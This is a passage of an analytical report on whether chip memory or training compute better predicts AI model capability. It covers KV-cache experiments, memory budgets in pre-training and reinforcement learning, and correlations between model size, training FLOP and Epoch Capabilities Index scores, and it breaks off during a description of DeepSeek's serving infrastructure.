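The amount of cache a model needs also depends on its training. *Training Large Reasoning Models Efficiently via Progressive Thought Encoding* (2026) describes models that learn to reason with a truncated cache. Averaged over four maths benchmarks and several cache sizes, they scored 39.4%, compared with 33.0% after a standard form of light fine-tuning and 30.3% for the baseline. The average includes results with large caches, so some of the gain may come from better training overall rather than a reduced need for cache.

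Very long reasoning chains don't always need a growing cache. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) keeps the cache for only the prompt, the first line of thought and a few later revisions. Its accuracy exceeded the best result from budget forcing and stayed stable as the chain grew. With ordinary budget forcing, too many revisions eventually make answers worse.

### Unreliable or unable

A model may fail a problem once through bad luck, so *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) examines whether a small model given several tries can match a large one. The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models on four programming benchmarks. The software ran each candidate program on some visible tests, chose one that passed, and scored it on hidden tests.

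| Benchmark | 7 billion, eight attempts | 32 billion, one attempt | Speed advantage of the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times |

The smaller model needed less than a quarter of the memory, including the caches of all eight attempts. It was also faster on a B200, which processed all eight attempts as one batch. On MBPP+, eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one. This advantage shrinks when a chip is already serving many users.

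This comparison favors the smaller model, since the larger one could also try eight times. The share of tasks with at least one correct program among 50 attempts is a better measure of what each model can solve at all. On BigCodeBench, the 32-billion-parameter model led by 8.7 points with one attempt but by only 1.4 points with 50, so it was more reliable but could solve hardly any additional tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the gap was still 5.7 points after 50 attempts, or about ten of the 175 problems. Even after 500 attempts, 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks had no correct program.

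It also helps only if the system can recognize a correct answer. A 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 53.5% on BigCodeBench after 50 attempts when it had to write its own tests, compared with 67.9% when it used the benchmark's tests.

In another experiment, Galanti and colleagues compared Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, with a version that stores each weight in about one bit. The compressed version has the same number of parameters but uses less than a tenth of the memory.

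| Benchmark | One attempt, 16-bit | One attempt, 1-bit | Any of 50 correct, 16-bit | Any of 50 correct, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 85.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 68.9% | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 14.6% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 19.2% | 70.8% | 72.3% |

The compressed model was less reliable, but over 50 attempts it solved almost as many tasks as the original, or slightly more. It needed two to four attempts to match the original's single-attempt score. It used less memory, but matching that score on a B200 took longer than with the original on three of the four benchmarks, up to 2.4 times as long on MBPP+.

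Replacing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one put some LiveCodeBench problems out of reach, but removing over nine tenths of the bytes from a 27-billion-parameter model did not. This is evidence against memory in bytes as a measure of what a model can solve, though it comes from two different model families and from programs written in a single turn. It doesn't show whether training FLOP is a better measure, because the 7-billion model has fewer parameters than the 32-billion one and, if Alibaba trained both on the same data, also used less training FLOP.

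## Measurements of frontier training runs: where memory is the limit

Most of these experiments varied the memory available to existing models. Memory could also limit which models a developer can build. Frontier models go through two main stages of training, and memory matters much more in the second. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, and the chips process many tokens in parallel. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which it generates one token at a time.

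### What the chips must hold during pre-training

Inference needs one or two bytes per parameter, plus the KV cache. Training needs far more, because the computer has to work out how to change each parameter:

- The weights take two bytes per parameter in 16-bit form.
- The gradients take four. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly.
- The optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters, takes twelve. It keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages based on past gradients, at four bytes each.
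- The activations are the intermediate results of every layer. The chips keep them until they work backwards through the model, and their size grows with the number of tokens in progress.

Without the activations, this comes to 18 bytes per parameter, or about 12 TB for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips with 80 GB each, or 164 TB in total. About 150 of those chips could hold the weights, gradients and optimizer data.

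Activations are the harder part. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, breaks down the memory V3 would need on each of 256 chips if the engineers took no special measures:

| Data | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| Precise weights and optimizer averages | 32.1 GB |
| Activations | 131.0 GB |
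| Total | 199.5 GB |

An H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Spreading the experts or the layers over more chips would shrink the first two rows but not the third, so NVIDIA's engineers reduce the activations. They save 26 GB by multiplying by the gating values earlier in each expert's calculation, which gives the same result but leaves fewer intermediate numbers to store. Storing some activations in 8 bits saves another 16 GB. The largest saving, 42 GB, comes from discarding results that are quick to compute and recomputing them when needed, which adds less than 5% more arithmetic.

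If these savings are additive, 115 GB remain. Storing the optimizer's averages in fewer bits, moving data to ordinary server memory and splitting the model more finely bring the total below 80 GB. Memory is therefore an obstacle in pre-training, but developers can overcome it with careful engineering and a little extra computation.

The size of the training batch has little effect on this. The speeds that Zhao and colleagues report imply that each of V3's training steps covered about 63 million tokens. The chips process a few sequences, add the gradients to a running sum, free the memory and continue with the next ones, so they never hold the activations of all these tokens at once.

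### Arithmetic and time

By the rule of thumb, V3's pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 3.7 × 10²⁴ is higher because it includes attention to earlier tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10²⁴, using its own formulas.

At their peak 16-bit speed, 2,048 H800s would take 21 days to perform the 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training. DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip hours, which is 54 days on that cluster. The chips therefore averaged 39% of their peak speed, which matches the utilization that Zhao and colleagues measured.

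Little of the lost time came from the work that memory bandwidth limits most. Updating the parameters involves much reading and writing and hardly any arithmetic, but it took only 0.29 of the 19.9 seconds in each step. Chips sat idle for about 2 seconds because DeepSeek had divided the layers among groups of chips, and some groups had no work at the start and end of a step. Limited memory capacity partly caused this delay, since a model that fit on one chip would not need to be divided.

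A developer with less memory can still train the same model. NVIDIA measured how fast two other clusters process V3's training tokens, so the time for all 14.8 trillion follows by division:

| Cluster | HBM | Time to pre-train V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek's run) | 164 TB | 54 days |
| 1,024 H100s | 82 TB | 118 days |
| 256 GB200s | 49 TB | 166 days |

The GB200 is a newer chip with 192 GB of memory. NVIDIA forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so a real run would probably be somewhat slower. The smallest cluster would still finish in under six months with less than a third of DeepSeek's HBM. It would perform the same number of operations and produce an equally good model. In pre-training, memory sets a minimum cluster size. Above that minimum, arithmetic speed and time determine how much training a model gets.

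The minimum memory rises with total parameters, so MoE designs raise it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at 18 bytes each it needs 29 TB before activations. That would fill the memory of 360 H100s, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier developers.

### What slows MoE training down

MoE models use chips less efficiently than dense ones. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication, the arithmetic AI chips are built for, took about 70% of the time for a dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters but less than 50% for V3. If the multiplications ran equally fast in both, V3 would take about 1.4 times as long for the same number of operations. This loss is small compared with what V3 saves by needing only a tenth as many operations per token as Llama.

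Memory is only one of the causes. Choosing experts and sorting tokens adds about 9% to the time for a layer. Some experts get too many tokens while others wait. The many small calculations also need separate instructions from the server's CPU, which cannot always send them quickly enough. Sending tokens between chips takes 30 to 40% of the time for V3 if unoptimized, but NVIDIA reduces this to under 5% by doing other calculations during the transfers.

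NVIDIA also describes the small expert calculations as often limited by memory bandwidth, with about 128 tokens per expert, fewer than the roughly 295 needed to reach the ridge point of an H100. But the 128 figure is the average for a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. In the configurations NVIDIA tested, 64 chips pool their tokens, so each expert should receive at least 4,096 tokens at a time, and by the roofline model arithmetic would be the limit.

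Memory capacity can still make training faster indirectly. On H100s, overlapping calculations with transfers requires extra memory, which is available only because 8-bit storage frees it. On GB200s, the engineers could divide the layers into four groups instead of eight and had to recompute less. Each GB200 processed 2.8 times as many tokens per second as an H100. NVIDIA attributes this to more bandwidth, faster arithmetic and better support for 8-bit numbers, but did not measure how much each contributed.

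### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats the same cycle many times. *RollPacker*, a 2025 paper on faster training software, divides it into three stages, as *RollPacker* (2025) and similar work usually do:

1. The current model generates several answers, or rollouts, to each of a set of prompts.
2. Other programs score the answers. They may run a piece of code against tests, or use a second model to judge the text.
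3. The training software adjusts the parameters so that answers like the successful ones become more likely.

The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Pre-training can reuse the same text, but old rollouts soon lose their value because the changed model would give different answers. As *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the software has to keep generating new rollouts.

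The first stage is ordinary decoding, the same work as serving a user. *SortedRL* (2026) names limited HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on rollout speed, and Zhao and colleagues call inference throughput a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. The third stage resembles pre-training, because the whole answer already exists and the chips can process its tokens in parallel.

Training and generation often run on the same chips. When generation starts, the software moves the data held for training out of HBM to make room for caches, and moves it back afterwards. NVIDIA gives maximum answer lengths of 128,000 or even a million tokens, with averages of a quarter to half that, so the chips must have room for rare answers that are far longer than the rest.

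### How long generation takes

Generation takes the largest share of a training step when answers are long. *History Rhymes* (2025) draws on experience training large models and on recorded workloads. It reports that with answers limited to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a maths model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95%. *SortedRL* reports 70% at the 16,000-token limit.

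Other measurements are lower. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), generation took 58% to 71% of the time in each of the first 20 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model. The survey *Rollout Efficiency* measured 49% on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) used a cluster well suited to generation, running 64 copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 H200 chips. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Generating 1.5 times as many answers made a step 1.21 times as long, and generating three times as many made it 1.83 times as long. Both results imply that generation took about 42% of an ordinary step. The share would be higher with fewer copies or larger models, according to the paper.

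Memory limits only part of this time. A few answers are much longer than the others, and the update usually cannot start until the last one is finished. In one step that *EfficientRollout* recorded with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half the answers were complete after 10 seconds and 99% after 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. An idle chip does not use its memory, so the share of time spent on generation is an upper limit on the share that memory bandwidth could explain.

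Adding chips would do little to speed up the last few answers, because the tokens of each answer have to be generated one after another. Faster memory would help, since a chip working on a single answer spends most of its time reading weights. The memory bandwidth of each chip therefore matters more here than the cluster's total.

### What training FLOP leaves out

Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the model learns from every token it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning, yet it can take 90% of the time. When it does, the chips perform operations about 27 times as fast during learning as during generation.

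A small addition to training FLOP can therefore occupy a cluster for a long time. The next table is based on the assumptions that reinforcement learning adds 10% to the operations of pre-training and that updates run as efficiently as pre-training. It excludes scoring time.

| Generation's share of step time | Chip time for reinforcement learning, compared with pre-training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
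| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 150% |

Two developers with the same training FLOP could therefore need very different amounts of hardware. If idle chips explain most of the difference, better scheduling would remove it. If slow memory reads explain it, the developer with more memory bandwidth can train a model more in the same time, so memory bandwidth is an input to training, as arithmetic speed is in pre-training.

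Ability does not rise in proportion to practice, however. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that the early part of reinforcement learning brought a disproportionate share of the final improvement, though only with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The quality of the practice tasks also matters. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek used standard learning methods and credits nearly all the gains from post-training, the training after the main run, to more varied tasks with answers that software can check. This supports the view that generated experience improves models, but it doesn't show how much generation was necessary.

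### Reinforcement learning's share of the whole

How much this matters depends on how large reinforcement learning is compared with pre-training, and few developers publish figures. For V3, DeepSeek reports 5,000 chip hours of post-training out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. That figure is from 2024, and it excludes the hours spent training a model from the R1 series, which V3 imitated to acquire part of its reasoning ability.

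MiniMax-M1, an MoE reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a better example. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that M1's reinforcement learning used 512 H800s for three weeks. That is 258,000 chip hours, about 50 times as many as V3's entire post-training used.

The same table lists 46 billion active parameters for M1 and 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pre-training from an earlier model. By the rule of thumb, that pre-training took 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, it would have taken about 1.5 million chip-hours, so reinforcement learning would account for about 15% of the combined time. That share would be smaller if the total included the earlier model's training. It would probably also be smaller if measured in operations rather than hours, because generation uses the arithmetic units poorly.

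Training DeepSeek's V4 models relies even more on generated text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for fields such as maths, programming and agent tasks. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists, using answers the single model had generated. Both stages need rollouts, and the first needs them for every specialist.

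The size of this stage can also matter for regulation. By the rule of thumb, pre-training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3% below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Reinforcement learning could easily make up the difference, as could the attention operations that the rule of thumb omits.

Closed laboratories usually publish neither the operations nor the chip hours for either stage. The evidence on generation's share of a reinforcement learning step is fairly good, because several groups have measured it, although mostly with small models. There is much less evidence on reinforcement learning's share of the chip time used to train a current frontier model. If that share is still close to V3's 0.2%, memory bandwidth hardly affects how such models are made. If it is 15% or more, the effect is substantial.

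### Ways to need less bandwidth

Developers can generate many answers, or rollouts, at once during training. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 rollouts per step as typical for a 32-billion-parameter model. If V3 generated that many at once on a single set of experts, the batch would be close to the 9,400 needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units fully busy. Unlike a public service, a training run has no users waiting for answers, so developers can wait until they have a large batch.

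*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* measured the limit of this advantage on four A40 chips, an older and cheaper type. Once the batch exceeded a certain size, generation time grew in proportion to the number of answers.

Large batches also need space for their caches. A dense model with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, a common design at 32 billion parameters, needs a 4.3 GB cache for an answer of 16,384 tokens. A batch of 8,192 such answers would need 35 TB, the entire HBM of 440 H100s, or 9.4 TB with V3's compressed cache. In practice, many answers are shorter, and the software can generate them in several rounds. The batch also shrinks as answers finish. If it followed the pattern of the Llama model above, only about 80 of the 8,192 answers would remain after a quarter of the generation time.

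Better software can reduce the amount of memory read per token. *EfficientRollout* and *Fast LLM Post-training* both use speculative decoding, in which the full model checks several drafted tokens at once, so each reading of the weights can yield more than one token. DeepSeek trained V4 to work with experts stored in 4 bits, and V4's smaller cache reduces the reading further. Such changes allow more reinforcement learning on the same hardware, so memory bandwidth alone does not determine how much can be done.

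A developer can also move generation to other chips. These chips need to hold only the weights and caches, not gradients or optimizer data, and they don't need especially fast arithmetic. Older chips or chips designed for inference could do the work, so they may matter for training as well as for serving customers. The V4 report describes a "preemptible" rollout service, which other jobs can interrupt. Such a service could use chips that are free only when customer demand is low. Some of the HBM used for training would then be outside the training cluster, and an observer who counted only that cluster would miss it.

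## Comparisons across released models: does size in memory predict capability?

The matched training experiments used small models. Developers also release much larger ones, often with enough detail to estimate their training FLOP, so both memory and training FLOP can be tested as proxies for capability at the scale that matters to regulators. But these comparisons are uncontrolled, so models that differ in size also differ in age, training data and purpose.

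### Twelve models on one scale

Comparing models requires a common measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, and good results on hard benchmarks count for more. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index started, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

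The next table uses scores and estimates of training FLOP from a dataset that Epoch AI published in May 2026. For MoE models, the estimates count only active parameters, as does *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training. The token counts are training FLOP divided by six times the active parameters, so for R1 and V3.2 they include an allowance for later training.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | ECI |
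|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 113.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 124.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 38 × 10²⁴ | 129.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Sept. 2024 | 72 billion | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec. 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
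| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan. 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 16 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 131.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
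| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec. 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 19 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan. 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Llama 3.1 405B used by far the most training FLOP, but seven of the other eleven models score at least two points higher. The two highest-scoring models have many parameters, but so do several with middling scores.

### Pairs that favour memory

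DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, but it stores 1.7 times as many parameters and scores four points higher in Epoch's estimates. Total parameters, unlike training FLOP, therefore rank the two models in the same order as their scores. The gap is uncertain because Epoch's ranges overlap, at 130.2 to 137.9 for V3 and 126.5 to 133.6 for Llama. A SemiAnalysis composite of four tests gives V3 94.1 and Llama 86, but it scales each score to the best model of its era, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

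Llama 3.1 405B may also score unusually low for its size. Qwen-2.5 72B came out two months later and scores about the same with less than a fifth of the parameters and about a fifth of the training FLOP, though both measures would have predicted a clear lead for Llama. Comparing V3 with Qwen instead still favors memory over training FLOP as a predictor. V3 has nine times Qwen's parameters, used 42% of its training FLOP and scores 3.7 points higher.

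Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick are a better-matched pair, because Meta released them on the same day and both use 17 billion parameters per token. Maverick stores nearly four times as many parameters as Scout and scores 2.5 points higher, although Meta trained it with about half the FLOP. The training experiments would predict this if Maverick's additional experts helped more than Scout's additional training tokens. But the uncertainty ranges overlap widely here too.

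The V3 result also depends on measuring size in parameters rather than bytes. Llama, the weaker model, was larger in bytes as released, because Meta published its weights in 16-bit form (810 GB), while V3's weights were in 8-bit form (671 GB).

### Pairs that count against it

Google's Switch-C, an MoE model from 2021, is the extreme case. It had about 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro five years later. A ranking by total parameters would place it level with V4-Pro and far above V3, but it was much weaker than later models a fraction of its size. Google trained it to fill in gaps in web text, so the difference is hard to measure with tests designed for models that answer questions.

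DeepSeek-V2 and Gemma 3 27B show the same problem on a common scale. V2 has nearly nine times as many parameters as Gemma, a dense model that Google released ten months later, but it scores 6.7 points lower. Gemma used more training FLOP than V2, by a factor of 2.3. Training FLOP therefore ranks the two models correctly by capability and memory does not, which is the reverse of the result for V3 and Llama.

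Sometimes neither size in memory nor training FLOP predicts capability. Mistral's Mixtral 8×22B and Microsoft's phi-3-small came out within a week of each other in April 2024, and both score about 121, though Mixtral has 141 billion parameters and phi-3-small has 7.4 billion. Epoch estimates that Mixtral also used eleven times as much training FLOP, but its figure for Mixtral is speculative.

A third kind of comparison holds memory fixed. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 by training it to reason, which left the number of parameters unchanged. Epoch estimates that this raised total training FLOP by only about 6%, yet the score rose by 6.7 points. DeepSeek then continued to improve the same design:

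| Model | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Dec. 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| R1 | Jan. 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137.2 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| V3.2 | Dec. 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |

Within a year, the score rose by 13 points with the same weight memory and 27% more training FLOP. Such a gain is much harder to achieve by scaling alone. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model also leads the 8-billion-parameter model by about 13 points, but it has 50 times the parameters and took 32 times the training FLOP.

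So size in memory does not reflect the improvement at all, and training FLOP mostly rises with it, but by far too little. The March update of V3 scores four points more than the original at the same estimated FLOP. R1's longer chains of thought need a larger KV cache, but its parameter count does not include that memory.

Scores also rose over a longer period among dense models with 65 to 72 billion parameters. Meta's first LLaMA 65B scores 109.3, Llama 2 70B scores 113.1, Llama 3 70B scores 122.7 and Llama 3.3 70B scores 127.5. Training FLOP rose about thirteenfold over the series, and most of the gain came with that increase. But Epoch estimates that Meta used slightly less training FLOP for Llama 3.3 than for Llama 3, and Llama 3.3 still scores about five points higher.

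Some models can also be compared at roughly equal training FLOP. Epoch estimates that three reasoning models from the second half of 2025 took between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a spread that is probably smaller than the error in the estimates. Qwen3-235B scores 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which the newsletter Understanding AI lists with 1 trillion parameters, scores 145.6. Kimi K2 Thinking takes four times the memory of Qwen3-235B, with no visible gain in score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about half as many parameters as Qwen3-235B and a similar estimated training FLOP, but it scores 140.8, so memory may still have mattered for smaller models.

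### Rank correlations

It is easy to pick a pair of models that suits an argument, but a rank correlation summarises many models at once. It is 1 if sorting the models by size gives the same order as sorting them by score, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The table shows rank correlations with the ECI for 40 open-weight models from Epoch's May dataset, released between February 2023 and January 2026. It leaves out interim updates such as the March version of V3.

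| Models | Number | Total parameters | Training FLOP | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 28 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| MoE | 12 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| All | 40 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Training FLOP predicts capability better than total parameters do, both among dense models and among MoE models. The gap nearly closes when the groups are combined, because MoE models are on average larger, newer and more capable than dense ones. Much of the combined correlation with total parameters comes from this difference between the groups, so the combined figures alone could make the two proxies look about equally good.

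Overall, release date alone predicts how the 40 models rank in capability better than either size in memory or training FLOP does. Developers have increased both over the years while also improving their methods.

A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that runs through a third quantity. With release date held fixed in this way, the order changes:

| Models | Total parameters | Training FLOP |
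|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| MoE | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| All | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Total parameters now predict capability slightly better than training FLOP among dense models and clearly better in the full sample. When the other proxy is also held fixed, the correlation with capability across all 40 models is 0.63 for total parameters and 0.23 for training FLOP.

This is the best evidence for memory in the cross-model data, but it is fragile. Newer models are better partly because developers used more training FLOP on them. Holding release date fixed removes some of that effect, and it removes more from training FLOP (which has a rank correlation of 0.77 with release date) than from total parameters (0.64). The raw figures therefore overstate how well training FLOP tracks capability, and the adjusted ones probably understate it. The 40 models are also not independent, since nine belong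 to Meta's Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.3 series, and DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2 share one design. With only 12 MoE models, the partial correlations of 0.48 and 0.32 could both be due to chance.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) takes a similar approach with training FLOP, regressing models' benchmark error on training compute, release date and developer. Most of its data come from a public leaderboard of open models that ran until March 2025, and the researchers collected token counts by hand. The equation starts from a power law in training compute alone, so it offers little evidence on whether adding stored parameters would improve the prediction. The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models because their data did not include the compute those models use while answering. The V3 and R1 comparison suggests that excluding them was sensible, but doing so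 removes the kind of model on which the two proxies do worst.

### Six models from early 2026

Comparing models of nearly the same age also reduces the effect of release date. Six leading open models came out between late January and late April 2026. Their scores come from a later edition of Epoch AI's index and should not be compared with those in the earlier tables, because Epoch recalculates all scores when it adds new results. The sizes of the DeepSeek and Kimi models come from the company blog Kimchi, and the size of GLM-5.1, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*.

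| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 144.1 | 140.9–149.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 147.0 | 143.8–152.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 150.7 | 147.3–156.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 148.4 | 145.5–154.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |
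| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |

Score has a rank correlation of 0.64 with total parameters and 0.70 with active parameters. Six models are too few to distinguish either correlation from chance, or the two from each other. Epoch gives training FLOP for only two of the models, Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) and V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴), and the one with more training FLOP scored higher.

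The small differences are more informative. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 model has 11 times the parameters of the smaller one but scores only 2.9 points higher, well within the uncertainty. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores three points higher than K2.5 with no more parameters. V4-Pro, the largest of the six models, ranks third.

Scores on a single test can track model size even less closely. Keenable lists reported scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. Inkling, a Thinking Machines model with 975 billion parameters, scores 87.2%. A smaller model in the same family, with 276 billion parameters, came out two weeks later and scores 89.5%. Google's dense Gemma 4 31B scores 84.3%, and GLM-5.1, which has 24 times as many parameters, scores only two points higher. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, and scores near the maximum leave little room for differences between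 models.

### What else differs between the models

Release date is a proxy for many changes, including how much training each parameter gets. In 2022 the open model BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and about two training tokens for each, according to Epoch AI. Qwen3-235B had about 150 tokens per stored parameter and 1,600 per active one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. A gigabyte of weights from 2025 has therefore had far more training than a gigabyte from 2022. Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier, so a given amount of memory holds a more capable model each year.

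The spread of reasoning models is another such change. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Comparing models from before and after that date mixes the effect of size with the effect of reasoning training. Most of the large MoE models in the sample came out after it and most of the dense ones before, which could make stored parameters look more useful than they are.

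Neither size in memory nor training FLOP reflects data quality. Training a given model on ten trillion carefully chosen tokens takes as much FLOP as training it on ten trillion poor ones. Microsoft relied heavily on filtered and artificially generated text for its Phi models, which may be why phi-3-small could match Mixtral. Another possible reason is that such text resembles benchmark questions. Epoch warns that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and says there is some evidence that makers of open models do so more aggressively. Since nearly all the models with a known size are open, this could distort the whole comparison.

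Distillation also hides resources, because a model trained on another model's answers gains some of the teacher's ability, but its figures include neither the teacher's training FLOP nor its memory. For instance, DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 70B on R1's answers, and it takes up exactly as much memory as the original. V3 also had a teacher from the R1 series. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations listed for V3 in Epoch's table exclude that teacher's training, which weakens the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B.

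Distillation may also raise benchmark scores more than other abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and came third on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis at release, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter article by scaling01. But in tests by British and American government institutes, it achieved no full exploits of software flaws, whereas the leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks. The Decoder, which reported the results, names distillation as a possible explanation. The much smaller GLM-5.2 had no full exploits either, so the larger model did no better on this measure of an ability that regulators particularly care about.

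Even without distillation, the final training run is only part of the work of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went mostly to experiments and other development, which can improve a model without raising its training FLOP or its size.

Number formats matter only for memory, so ranking models by parameters can give a different order than ranking them by bytes, as it does for V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3, but its weights take up only about a quarter more space because its experts are stored in 4 bits. Epoch's entry for Llama 4 Maverick is an 8-bit version, and many operators compress models further after release, so comparing models by bytes requires choosing which version of each to count.

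The most serious gap is that developers publish neither parameter counts nor training FLOP for the leading models. In September 2026 the top three on the index were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162), according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The correlations therefore describe open models, whose best scores were about ten points lower, and may not hold for the models that concern regulators most.

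Outsiders can sometimes estimate a closed model's training FLOP from its developer's hardware and spending. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, over 100 times as many as R1. GPT-4.5 scores 137.7 and R1 scores 139.9. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so this is another case in which training FLOP doesn't capture the effect of reasoning training. Without knowing GPT-4.5's size, we can't tell whether memory would have predicted these scores any better.

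## Deployed services and the world's stock of AI memory

The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but analysts can estimate how many chips the industry has bought and how much memory those chips carry. These totals might measure how many users or automated agents AI companies can serve at once, though they can't identify the most capable model. Whether they measure this capacity depends on how real services use their chips, which few companies have described in detail.

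### One day of DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek's *open-infra-index* (2025), a collection of software and documentation, includes an account of the company's own service for V3 and R1. It covers 24 hours from 27 to 28 February 2025. DeepSeek ran both models on servers with eight H800s each and gives these figures:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Servers in use | 227 on average, 278 at peak |
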